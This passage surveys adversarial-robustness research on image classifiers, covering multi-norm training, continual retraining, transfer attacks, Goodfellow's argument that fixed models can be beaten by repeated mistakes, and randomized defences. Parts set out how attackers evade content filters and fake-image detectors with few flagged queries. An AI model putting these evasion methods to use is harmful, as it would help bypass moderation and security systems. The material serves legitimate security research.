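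Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker alters an input from class +1. The strong feature usually still points to +1, but the weak features now point to −1. An input from class −1 altered by the ℓ1 attacker has the same pattern. The two altered inputs follow exactly the same distribution but belong to opposite classes, so any classifier that does well on one must do badly on the other. Its accuracy averaged over the two attacks cannot exceed 50%, which is what a classifier that always gives the same answer achieves.

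The conflict on CIFAR-10 was much milder. From here on, union accuracy means the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly under every attack on a given list. Tramèr and Boneh used budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1:

| Training | Union accuracy, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.1% |
| Both, "avg" | 59.4% |
| Both, "max" | 61.1% |

Separate models scored 71.0% against ℓ∞ and 66.2% against ℓ1, so a single model could have reached 66.2% against both if the two defenses did not conflict. The "max" model scored about five points lower than that. It classified all its training images correctly, so the gap arose only on new images.

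An attacker can also combine attacks on the same image. Tramèr and Boneh combined a rotation and shift with an ℓ∞ change, using a fraction of each attack's budget so that the two fractions added up to one. A model trained on both attacks with the "max" method was 65.7% accurate when the attacker could use either attack on each image, but only 56.0% accurate when the attacker could mix them.

On MNIST, training against three norms at once failed for a different reason. The model learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had. An ℓ∞ attacker cannot raise a dark pixel above that threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can, but the gradient is zero until the pixel crosses it, so PGD doesn't find the change. Training against a strong gradient attack can thus produce obfuscated gradients, which make a model look robust when it is not. Attacks that use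 no gradients reduced this model's accuracy to about 50%.

Later methods reduced the computation needed to train against several norms. E-AT, from 2022, picks either an ℓ∞ or an ℓ1 attack at random and leaves out ℓ2. A linear classifier shows why this can still protect against ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ1 attacker can shift the classifier's score by up to 12 times the largest absolute weight, and the ℓ∞ attacker by up to 0.031 times the sum of the absolute weights. The largest absolute weight times that sum is at least the sum of the squared weights, so the larger of the two shifts is at least √(12 × 0.031), or about 0.61, times the ℓ2 norm of the weights. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can shift the score by at most 0.5 times that norm.

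Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, compared these methods on a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1:

| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Avg" | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| "Max" | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

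RAMP trains on the worse of two attacks and penalises differences between the model's outputs on them. It also mixes in part of an ordinary training update to protect clean accuracy. Its advantage over "max" is no larger than the variation between training runs, though it takes less computation. When Jiang and Singh raised the ℓ2 budget to 1.5, the argument for leaving out ℓ2 no longer held, and E-AT's union accuracy fell to 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for "max".

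Jiang and Singh reached their highest union accuracy on CIFAR-10, 53.3%, by fine-tuning an existing WideResNet-70-16 that had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks with extra images. Fine-tuning to protect against the other norms lowered the network's accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks alone by about 11 points, from the 65.87% listed on RobustBench to 54.7%. On ImageNet, their best union accuracy was 29.1%. *S2O* (2026) reports further gains from adding a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights.

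Training on three norms gives some protection against other attacks. On six unfamiliar attacks, including fog, snow and elastic distortion, RAMP had a union accuracy of 26.1%, compared with 19.1% for a model trained only on ℓ∞. The accuracy that can be proven across several norms remains much lower than the accuracy measured in tests. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) reports a CIFAR-10 model with a certified union accuracy of 16.8%, using an ℓ1 budget of only 1, and a clean accuracy of 51.5%.

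### Retraining when a new attack appears

Developers don't have to foresee every attack if they can update the model quickly, much as software companies patch security holes. Dai and colleagues (2025) define this goal precisely. When the defender learns of a new attack, a grace period begins. During this period, the model's worst-case loss over all known attacks must stay within a loose limit, and afterward it must stay within a stricter one.

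Continual robust training starts with 100 epochs of adversarial training against known attacks, then adds ten epochs of fine-tuning for each new attack. Fine-tuning on the new attack alone makes the model less robust to the old ones. When a model trained on ℓ2 attacks was fine-tuned only on attacks that shift pixel positions, its accuracy against ℓ2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%.

To reduce forgetting, Dai and colleagues penalise the distance between the model's scores on an ordinary picture and on its altered version. Let d₁ and d₂ be the furthest that two attacks can move the scores, averaged over the pictures. If the loss is bounded and changes by at most M times the distance the scores move, then

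loss under attack 1 − loss under attack 2 ≤ M × (d₁ + d₂) + D,

where D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of pictures grows. Small values of d₁ and d₂ keep the two losses close together. But the penalty only reduces the distance for attacks used in training. The bound gives a reason to expect some protection against an unknown attack, without guaranteeing any.

With the penalty, the same fine-tuning reduced ℓ2 accuracy only from 69.8% to 62.2%. The main version of the method also keeps using old attacks. It picks one attack for each batch and favours those with high recent error. Dai and colleagues introduced four attacks in turn on CIFAR-10:

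| Latest attack learned | ℓ2 | Pixel shifts | ℓ∞ | Colour | Union, known attacks | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 69.8% | 17.2 hours |
| Pixel shifts | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 55.8% | 3.5 hours |
| ℓ∞ | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.7% | 2.9 hours |
| Colour | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% | 3.4 hours |

The penalty helped most against attacks the defender did not yet know about. It raised the first model's accuracy under pixel shifts from 2.1% to 48.2%, while lowering its clean accuracy from 91.2% to 89.4%. But updating the model can also weaken it against future attacks. Training it to resist pixel shifts reduced its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, which the defender did not yet know about, from 34.0% to 15.4%.

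Training from scratch with "max" on all four attacks gave a slightly higher union accuracy, 37.4%, but took 61 hours. Using "max" for each update, without the penalty, reached 36.0% in about the same total time as the penalised method. Its last update took 8.5 hours, compared with 3.4 for the penalised method, so the main advantage of continual robust training is that each update is faster. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch worked better than fine-tuning.

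The grace period starts only when the defender discovers an attack. An attacker who keeps a method secret can use it for months before the few hours of retraining begin. The defender must also be able to reproduce the attack to train on it. Talluri adds that the experiments used a closed list of attacks and offer no guarantee against other kinds. The model does not change between updates, so an attacker can keep reusing any mistake already found.

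### Adversarial examples made on robust models

An attacker without access to a model's weights can build adversarial examples on a substitute and hope that they transfer. In December 2025, Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained models make better substitutes than standard ones. They used four small ImageNet architectures as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They altered 2,000 pictures with a budget of 16/255, without sending any queries to the targets. The targets' average accuracies were:

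| Substitute | Robust target | Standard target |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the models use. They mapped which pixels influenced each model's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, a robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard network relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Other networks are likely to use the same large features, so an attack that disrupts those features works on more networks. The maps illustrate this explanation but do not test it directly.

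The test budget was eight times the 2/255 used in training, so the 13.2% does not measure robustness to changes of the size these models had trained on. Most of the robust models also classified fewer than 70% of ordinary pictures correctly, so part of their low score reflects mistakes they would have made without an attack. But Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern within the training budget. Adversarial examples fooled their CIFAR-10 network more often when made on a robust copy of it than when made on an ordinary network.

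A defender who tests only with standard substitute models will therefore overestimate how safe a robust model is. Keeping the weights secret also protects the model less than such tests suggest, because attackers can download robust models or train their own. Combining several robust models may add little security if they all depend on the same features.

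## The argument that any fixed model can be beaten

Training on more kinds of attack makes a classifier's mistakes rarer, but an attacker who can send the same picture again and again needs only one mistake. Ian Goodfellow, whose 2014 paper with colleagues introduced the one-step attack, therefore argued in *A Research Agenda* (2019) that any model that stays the same after training is a "sitting duck". He had described the repeated mistake in a 2018 lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, and he argued for models that change in a 2019 workshop talk, *The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples*. The argument rests on reasoning and simple arithmetic, not experiments.

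### What stays the same in a "static" model

"Static" can refer to a model's architecture, its weights, or its rule for turning an input into an answer. Any of these can stay the same while another changes.

In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) trained 100 versions of a classifier for each of four tasks, always with the same settings and architecture (the layout of the network's layers and connections). They mixed different unrelated pictures into each version's training data. Some altered pictures that fooled one version did not fool another, so the versions followed different rules even though they shared an architecture.

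Weights can change without affecting any answer. If a developer swaps two units in a hidden layer along with their connections, the list of weights changes but the network computes the same function, so every adversarial example that worked before the swap still works. How the system answers can also change while the weights stay frozen, for example if the program around the network records earlier inputs and refuses repeats.

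In Goodfellow's argument, a model is fixed if its rule for classifying pictures stays the same after training, and dynamic if that rule changes during use. A network that sends easy pictures through fewer layers is still fixed, because the same picture always takes the same route. A defence that resizes each picture by a random amount is also fixed, because the probability of each answer to a given picture never changes, even though the answer may vary from one run to the next.

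Elnawawy and Mitra (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, apply the words to defences. They call a defence static if it does not adapt to new threats and dynamic if it does, which usually takes more computation. By this definition, the retrained models of Dai and colleagues would count as a dynamic defence, but each one is fixed until its next update.

### The premises

Tests of image classifiers normally assume that the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, and that each is drawn independently of the others. Adversarial examples violate the first assumption, and a correlated attack violates the second because the attacker chooses each input based on earlier results.

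Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly after the worst allowed change to each one. The attacker chooses the change but not the picture, so robust accuracy does not measure correlated attacks. A model with 75% robust accuracy fails on one test picture in four, and an attacker who can also choose the picture will use one of those every time.

The simplest correlated attack does not alter pictures at all. In the test set attack, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, also discuss, the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. In Goodfellow's version, the attacker then submits that picture for as long as the model is in use. This works if four things are true:

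1. The model makes some mistakes.
2. The attacker can find one.
3. The attacker can use it repeatedly.
4. The model's rule does not change in the meantime.

The test set attack needs no new technique, so it works even on defences that have survived years of testing, and the argument does not depend on the long record of broken defences. Goodfellow applies the argument to certified defences too, because a proof that small changes to a picture cannot alter a correct answer does not correct the answers the model already gets wrong.

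### The error rate under a repeated mistake

Suppose a model misclassifies a share r of ordinary pictures and the attacker can submit m pictures in total. Each new picture has a probability r of being a mistake, so the attacker needs 1/r tries on average to find one. If the model is right until then and wrong ever after, its error rate on the attacker's inputs is

(m − 1/r) / m = 1 − 1/(rm).

Goodfellow gives the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate and an attacker who can submit 10,000 pictures. The attacker needs about 50 tries to find a picture the classifier gets wrong, and can then submit that picture the remaining 9,950 times, for a total error rate of about 99.5%. As the number of submissions grows, the total approaches 100% for any fixed model whose original error rate is above zero.

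Adversarial training makes this attack slightly easier because it increases the number of mistakes on ordinary pictures. Goodfellow makes the point without figures for particular models, but Bunzel's averages can supply them. A robust CIFAR-10 model with a clean error rate of 12.5% makes its first mistake after about eight tries. The same calculation for all three datasets, using the ℓ∞ budgets, gives these average numbers of tries:

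| Images | Best standard model | Average robust model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26 | 3 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 4 |

None of the 186 robust models that Bunzel examined matches the best standard model's accuracy on clean images, so on those images all of them would, on average, make a first mistake sooner than that model. If the attacker also knows the weights and can alter each image within the usual CIFAR-10 limit, a standard model fails on the first try and an average robust model fails after about two tries.

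Repetition also changes when a robust model is worth using. An attacker who can freely repeat a mistake reduces accuracy on attacked inputs to nearly zero for both standard and robust models. The robust model then loses its advantage but is still less accurate on ordinary pictures.

To keep the error rate under attack down to 5% over 10,000 tries, the formula requires an r of about 1 in 9,500, which Goodfellow rounds to 1 in 10,000. Even this is too lenient, because the formula treats every search as taking exactly 1/r tries. Some searches succeed much earlier and leave time for thousands of repeats. The attacker has found a mistake by try number i with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁱ, and averaging this over all m tries gives an expected error rate of

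1 − (1 − r) × (1 − (1 − r)ᵐ) / (rm).

When the error rate r is 2%, the result is still 99.5%. When r is 1 in 9,500, the result is about 38% instead of 5%, and r has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 to bring it down to 5%.

### Refusing to answer and answering at random

A developer might let the model decline to answer when its confidence is low. If it declines on nine out of ten of the pictures it would have got wrong, a 2% error rate falls to 0.2%. The attacker then needs about 500 tries instead of 50 to find a mistake, but can repeat it as easily as before, so the error rate over 10,000 tries is still about 95%.

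Randomness is more of an obstacle, because a picture that fools the model once may not fool it the next time. The attacker has to try each promising picture several times and estimate how often it works, then decide whether to settle for it or look for a better one. But if the model's probabilities are fixed, those estimates stay valid and become more accurate with more attempts.

Goodfellow shows that randomness alone cannot reduce the attacker's eventual success rate below one half if a wrong class is the most likely answer on even one picture. On that picture, the correct class is less likely than the wrong one, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so the correct class has a probability below one half. An attacker who repeats the picture therefore makes the model wrong more than half the time. An attacker who needs only one success gets it within two tries on average.

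### How easily an attacker can find a mistake

Every practical image classifier makes mistakes. Goodfellow thinks it reasonable to believe that, for many tasks, even the best possible classifier would be wrong on far more than 1 in 10,000 inputs, because some inputs are ambiguous. This is a judgement, and an attacker may gain little from a mistake on a picture that people also find ambiguous. Gilmer and colleagues cite stronger evidence from an artificial dataset, where an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that misclassified fewer than 1 in 100 million ordinary inputs.

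Finding a mistake often takes no expertise. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that people had posted after fooling a phone app that detects hot dogs. The pictures showed a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume, among other things. Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the robust MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues by drawing a line at a random angle across each digit. The attack used no knowledge of the model's weights, and the median number of tries needed to fool it was six.

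The attacker may not have to search for adversarial examples on the real system. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), researchers trained a substitute for an online digit classifier that returned only labels. They used the substitute to make adversarial examples, and the online classifier misclassified 84.24% of them. Searching elsewhere matters most when a failed attempt is dangerous, and Goodfellow uses the example of a guarded door to show how much difference it can make.

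Suppose a face recognition system controls entry to a secure building, and an intruder wears glasses with a printed pattern designed to fool it. A guard photographs each visitor and may arrest anyone the system rejects. An intruder who expects to be caught after one failure has a single try, so the chance of getting in is the system's error rate on such disguises. Goodfellow accepts that a low error rate on altered inputs is a real deterrent in this case, and adversarial training could help achieve it.

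If the intruders can buy the same system, they can test glasses at home and arrive with a pair that works. The error rate is then roughly the share of people who could get in with the right glasses. At 1%, the intruders would have to test about 100 people to find one who could, and that person would also need the skills for the job. Goodfellow regards this as a partial obstacle rather than a defence.

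Gilmer and colleagues doubt that intruders would choose patterned glasses. A guard might compare each visitor with the photograph that the system had matched, so a prosthetic disguise that fooled both the guard and the classifier would be a better choice. A classifier's mistake helps an intruder only if no other part of the security system catches it.

An attacker has much more freedom against a detector of faked pictures. Goodfellow imagines one that is 99% accurate on randomly chosen real and fake images. A propagandist uploads different fakes from anonymous accounts and sees which ones the detector flags. If it misses 1% of them, about 100 uploads are enough to find one that passes. Many different pictures could damage the same politician, so the propagandist can use whichever one gets through. The propagandist can then distribute that picture widely, and passing the detector makes it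 more believable. This works even if the model never repeats its mistake, because a single wrong verdict can mislead many people.

### Attackers who need a particular answer

The intruder at the door has a harder task than the propagandist, because the system must misidentify the intruder as someone who is allowed in. For a targeted attack like this, r is the rate at which the model gives the particular wrong answer the attacker wants. Goodfellow estimates r by dividing the ordinary error rate by the number of classes.

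For the CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate, this gives 0.2%, or about 500 tries. For an average robust ImageNet model, which misclassifies about 27% of ordinary pictures, it gives 0.027%, or about 3,700 tries. Goodfellow concludes that the test set attack is much less effective when the attacker needs a specific class, but still feasible on both datasets.

Dividing evenly can be far off for particular classes. Models confuse cats with dogs much more often than with trucks, so an attacker who wants the answer "dog" and can use a picture of a cat has a shorter search than the average suggests. Randomness is also a better defence here. With k classes, the most likely answer can be a wrong class with a probability only slightly above 1/k, so resubmitting the same picture no longer guarantees success half the time.

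### Limiting the number of tries

A service can limit how many pictures each user submits, or suspend users whose pictures it keeps rejecting. *Security Theater* (2018) describes attacks on classifiers in two stages. The attacker first uses a limited number of probes to learn about the classifier, then runs a campaign based on the results. These measures can prevent the campaign if they end the probing before the attacker has learned enough to run it.

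Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, examined how well such limits work on content filters. A social network may let a user upload a thousand harmless pictures but suspend an account after a few banned ones. Most attacks waste many banned uploads because they search for the smallest change that gets a picture past the filter by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes, and the filter flags around half of these tests.

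Debenedetti and colleagues started instead from a version that the filter accepted and moved towards the original picture in small steps, stopping at the first rejection. Each measurement took many accepted queries but only one rejection. They tested this on 200 pictures against a commercial detector of sexual images. To reach a median change of 32/255, which was noticeable but left the content recognisable, the new attack needed 311 queries, of which the detector flagged 79. The older attack needed 225 queries, but the detector flagged 172 of them.

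The commercial detector did not suspend users, so Debenedetti and colleagues used Meta's published rules, which restrict an account for a day after seven violations, to estimate the effect of suspensions. Under those rules, the new attack would use up about 12 accounts and the older one about 25. Suspensions would make the attack more expensive but would not prevent it, since attackers can buy accounts.

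The test set attack can take even less effort. If a filter misses 2% of banned pictures, an attacker who is willing to use any of them gets about 49 rejections before one is accepted, enough to use up seven accounts. Limits work better when identities are hard to replace, as at the guarded door.

People can also limit how long an attacker benefits from a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues note that users of a social network can report a banned picture that the filter missed, and that a driver can challenge a traffic fine if a camera misreads a licence plate. The classifier would make the same mistake again, but the system as a whole would correct it.

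### Replacing the model

Many companies update their classifiers from time to time, so the rule changes. *HAPI* (2022) recorded about 1.76 million predictions from commercial image, speech and text services between 2020 and 2022. The services' performance changed substantially over that time, and several became less accurate on particular test sets.

Updating the model helps only if it happens often enough. Suppose that every new model has a 2% error rate and shares no mistakes with the last one, so the attacker has to start again after each update. If the developer replaces the model after every 100 of the attacker's tries, the average error rate on those tries is about 57%. Replacing it after every ten tries would reduce this to about 10%, but few developers could train and check a new model that often.

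Real models share many of their mistakes. Shan and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker steals a classifier and the owner replaces it with another version trained for the same task. Adversarial examples made on the stolen model fooled that model 97.2% of the time on average, and its replacement 86.6% of the time. They had to add a filter to block most of the attacks that carried over. The attacks used deliberately altered pictures, so ordinary mistakes may carry over at a different rate.

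A better model can also fail where the old one succeeded. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, found pictures on which attacks failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one. This happened among leading robust image classifiers, even when the new model was more robust overall. An attacker whose old pictures stop working can therefore search again and may find mistakes that the old model did not make.

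### Fewer mistakes or a moving target

Gilmer and colleagues draw a different lesson from the test set attack. Many defences against small changes increase the error rate on ordinary pictures, which makes the simplest attack easier. Unless developers know what an attacker can do, they should assume that a model with more errors is less secure. Gilmer and colleagues recommend reducing errors on ordinary pictures and on pictures with random noise, shifts and other visible changes. To test whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks, developers should leave some kinds of change out of training.

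They also argue that researchers should start with attacks that people would use. Papers often describe an attacker who alters a stop sign almost invisibly to fool a self-driving car, but anyone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, and a classifier that resists tiny changes but recognises fewer ordinary signs may make the car less safe.

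Goodfellow co-wrote that paper, which includes his dissent from part of it. He objected to judging security by how much of the space of possible pictures a model gets wrong. The one-step attack produces only one altered version of each picture, a vanishingly small part of that space, yet an undefended model gets most of those versions wrong. He thought it mattered more whether an attacker could find a mistake easily, repeat it, and use it on other models. In his 2018 lecture, he added that if two models make equally many mistakes, the one whose mistakes are harder to find or less valuable to the attacker is more secure.

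In 2019 Goodfellow replied directly to the advice to reduce errors. Reducing r lengthens the search, but the attacker can exploit the first mistake just as thoroughly once it turns up. Whether the longer search is worth having depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try is independent, the chance of finding at least one mistake in n tries is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ:

| Error rate | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
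|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 74% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |

Reducing the error rate from 2% to 0.5% makes an attacker with one try four times less likely to succeed, but it makes almost no difference against an attacker with a thousand tries. Gilmer and colleagues' advice therefore suits the guarded door, while Goodfellow's objection suits the detector of faked pictures. The two approaches can also work together, because a lower error rate leaves more time for limits on use or changes to the model to take effect.

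### What the argument leaves unproved

The argument gives a reason to expect fixed models to fail when an attacker can search freely and repeat what works. It does not prove that a changing model would do better, and Goodfellow accepts that the simplest kind, which refuses repeated inputs, would do no better against an attacker with full knowledge of it. Such a model can stop an attacker who has found only one mistake. But a white-box attacker can collect 10,000 different mistakes on a private copy and submit each one once, so the model refuses none of them and its error rate is 100%.

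Such mistakes are easy to collect. A CIFAR-10 model with a 2% error rate misclassifies about 200 of the 10,000 test images without any attack, and PGD can produce many more mistakes.

Making the changes more complicated does not help by itself. If the model updates itself by a known procedure, using only inputs that the attacker can see, the attacker can run the same updates on a copy and always know the current rule. The updates have to depend on something hidden, such as secret random numbers or other users' pictures. Goodfellow hopes for a model that an attacker might know completely at one moment but would soon lose track of as it changed, though he does not describe how to build one.

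An attacker who doesn't know the current weights may still have working attacks, because each new version has to classify ordinary pictures correctly, which limits how far its decision boundary can move. Most of the attacks that Shan and colleagues made using a stolen model also fooled its replacement.

Goodfellow expects that changing the model will be necessary but not sufficient. He suggests combining it with limits on use, refusals to answer, and requests for correct labels when the model detects suspicious activity. He warns that adding one of these without the others may bring no measurable benefit. This makes the proposal hard to test, because if a changing model fails under attack, the idea may be wrong or another part of the defence may be missing.

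## Models that change after training

An attacker who has the weights of an adversarially trained model can try out every attack on a private copy first. Developers have tried to make this practice less useful. Some defences pick a classifier at random for each image, or adjust the model to the images it receives. Others keep a record of earlier queries, or replace the model from time to time. Many of these defences scored ten points or more above adversarial training in their developers' own tests. Most of that lead disappeared when other researchers designed attacks specifically for them, though a few small gains remained.

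### A small game of chance

Suppose an attacker can alter a picture of a cat in two ways, and each alteration fools a different classifier:

| | Alteration a | Alteration b |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | wrong | right |
| Classifier B | right | wrong |

If the defender always uses A, the attacker chooses alteration a and always wins. Always using B is no better. But a defender who has both classifiers can toss a fair coin to choose between them after the picture arrives. The attacker then has to choose an alteration without knowing which classifier the defender will use, and succeeds half the time. If the coin is uneven, the attacker can succeed more often by choosing the alteration that fools the classifier more likely to be used.

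In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) work through a version of this game on a line. Half of all inputs are at 0 and belong to class −1. The rest are split equally between −1 and 1 and belong to class +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier assigns class +1 only to inputs left of −½, and another only to inputs right of ½. Each misclassifies a quarter of unaltered inputs, and the attacker can make either one misclassify every input.

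Choosing between the two classifiers with a fair coin flip lowers the error under attack to three quarters. The attacker can still move every class +1 input to 0, where both classifiers output −1. But the attacker can only move an input that starts at 0 left or right, and each direction fools only one classifier.

The attacker must also randomize. If the attacker moved every input at 0 to the right, the defender could switch to the classifier that answers correctly there, and the error would fall to one half. If the attacker instead picks left or right at random, neither side can gain by changing its odds. This is a mixed Nash equilibrium.

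The coin improves on these two classifiers, but it is not the best possible defence. A classifier that always answered −1 would be wrong on half the inputs, with or without an attack. If the coin's odds stay constant, the model is also still fixed in Goodfellow's sense, so an attacker can resubmit the altered cat image until the model misclassifies it.

### What the theory guarantees

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. The mixture combines the original classifier with a second one that is the best response to the best attack on the first. The proof covers two-class problems in which any input could belong to either class, and it assumes a deterministic attacker who incurs a small penalty for altering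 inputs.

Meunier and colleagues removed the restrictions on the attacker and proved that if both sides can randomize their strategies, it does not matter who commits first. The lowest error the defender can guarantee, or at least approach, equals the highest error the attacker can force without knowing the defender's choice.

Neither theorem shows that randomizing helps on photographs. Meunier and colleagues note that when the classes are far enough apart, a classifier that doesn't randomize can already be the best possible. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the CIFAR-10 classes may be that far apart. The best probabilities for a randomized classifier are also hard to find. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) describes many general algorithms for finding equilibria as impractical or infeasible for this game.

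Meunier and colleagues trained up to four networks together, adjusting the probability of using each one during training. On CIFAR-10, these mixtures gained a little over one percentage point of robust accuracy compared with a single adversarially trained network. Training two networks this way took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and four took about twelve times as long.

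### Why averaging over the coin misleads

The usual attack on a model that makes random choices follows the gradient averaged over those choices. If the model picks randomly between two classifiers, an attacker who knows both classifiers and the probability of each can compute this average exactly. Pinot and colleagues used this attack to test such a mixture on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. A single adversarially trained model had 42% accuracy under attack, while a mixture that used a second classifier a fifth of the time had 55%.

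*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) proved for linear classifiers that the averaged attack can miss adversarial examples that are easy to find. Suppose an attacker can change two input values by u₁ and u₂, where the combined change has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1. Classifier A's score is 0.9 + u₁ and B's is 0.9 + u₂, and an answer is wrong when the score is negative. Setting u₁ to −1 and u₂ to 0 lowers A's score to −0.1 and fools it. Swapping the two values fools B. But the averaged gradient points equally in both directions, so the attack lowers each value by 0.71, which leaves both scores at 0.19 and fools neither classifier. If a fair coin picks the classifier, accuracy measured with the averaged attack would be 100%, when the true figure is 50%.

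Running the attack more times doesn't fix this. In the example, the diagonal change produces the highest average loss, so a better search for high loss finds it again. When Dbouk and Shanbhag ran the averaged attack with ten random restarts, the measured accuracy of one mixture went up slightly.

Their own attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time, starting with the most likely. For each, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and tries to push the picture across. It keeps the new change only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. These are results for mixtures built with the method of Pinot and colleagues:

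| Images and network | One robust model | Mixture, averaged attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Simple arithmetic could have shown that the figure of 61.1% was too high. The mixture used the robust model about 90% of the time, and PGD left that model 45.7% accurate. An attacker who ignored the second classifier would therefore have left the mixture at most 0.9 × 45.7% + 10%, or about 51%, accurate. The mixture's accuracy under ARC is close to 0.9 × 45.7%, or about 41%, which is roughly what one would expect if the second classifier always failed. Using the robust model every time would have given the highest accuracy under attack.

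Mixtures also fail when one alteration can fool several classifiers at once. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks from DVERGE, a method that trains networks to have different weaknesses. Each was about 87% accurate on adversarial examples made for the others. If no alteration had fooled more than one network, a mixture that picked among the three at random with equal probability would have been right about two thirds of the time, but its accuracy under ARC was 14.9%.

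### When a random choice does help

The same two researchers later worked out exactly when a random choice between two classifiers helps. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Dbouk and Shanbhag write η₁ and η₂ for the shares of pictures on which an attacker can fool each classifier. P is the share on which the attacker can fool either one, but never both with the same change. Mixing beats using the better classifier alone only if P is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. The best odds are then even, and the error under attack is

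½ × (η₁ + η₂ − P).

If an attacker can fool each classifier on 50% of pictures and P is 10%, choosing between them with a fair coin lowers the error to 45%. Even in the best case, where no change fools both, the error is 25%. Pairing a robust classifier with a fragile one fails because P must exceed the difference between their errors. That difference is large, and P is rarely larger because adversarial examples transfer so well between models.

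Dbouk and Shanbhag used this result to design BARRE, a method that trains several robust classifiers in sequence. Each classifier starts from the previous one's weights and trains on attacks against the whole mixture, including itself. On CIFAR-10, four ResNet-18 networks trained this way had 83.5% clean accuracy and 52.1% robust accuracy under ARC, compared with 81.0% and 48.7% for one network.

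Most of the gain in robust accuracy needs no special training. Four networks that differed only in their random starting weights reached 51.4%. Combining the outputs of several networks without randomness gave about the same robust accuracy as BARRE, but required running all of them on every picture. Choosing one at random takes no more computation per picture than using a single network.

### Dent and the last move

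In all these mixtures, the choice of classifier doesn't depend on the picture. Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, proposed Dent, a defence in which the model updates itself after the altered picture arrives. An attacker can normally study the finished model before acting, but with Dent the defender moves last.

The defender doesn't know the correct label, so Dent needs a goal that does not depend on it. It lowers the entropy of the model's answer,

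H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ),

where each p is the probability the model gives to one of the k classes. Entropy is high when the model is unsure. If it gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the entropy is 0.67. At 99% and 1% it is 0.06. Dent follows the gradient of the entropy to adjust a small group of weights, which scale and shift the values passing through the network's normalisation layers.

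The basic version makes 30 updates that are shared across a batch of 128 pictures. Dent+ gives each picture its own adjustment and needs only six updates. It also rewards the model for spreading its answers over the classes in the batch, which discourages it from becoming confident by giving every picture the same label. After each batch, the weights return to their original values.

For the CIFAR-10 model trained with robust self-training, Wang and colleagues measured 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack without Dent, 74.7% with Dent and 82.3% with Dent+. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Ten updates take about 26 times as much computation as running the fixed model.

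AutoAttack was a poor test, however. At every step, it followed the gradient of a model that had adapted to the previous version of the picture and would adapt again to the next. Wang and colleagues saw this as a strength of the defence, but it also meant that each gradient was out of date by the time the attack used it. They also tried two attacks designed for Dent. One used adversarial examples made on the unadapted network, and the other mixed altered pictures with ordinary ones. Dent still improved on adversarial training in both tests.

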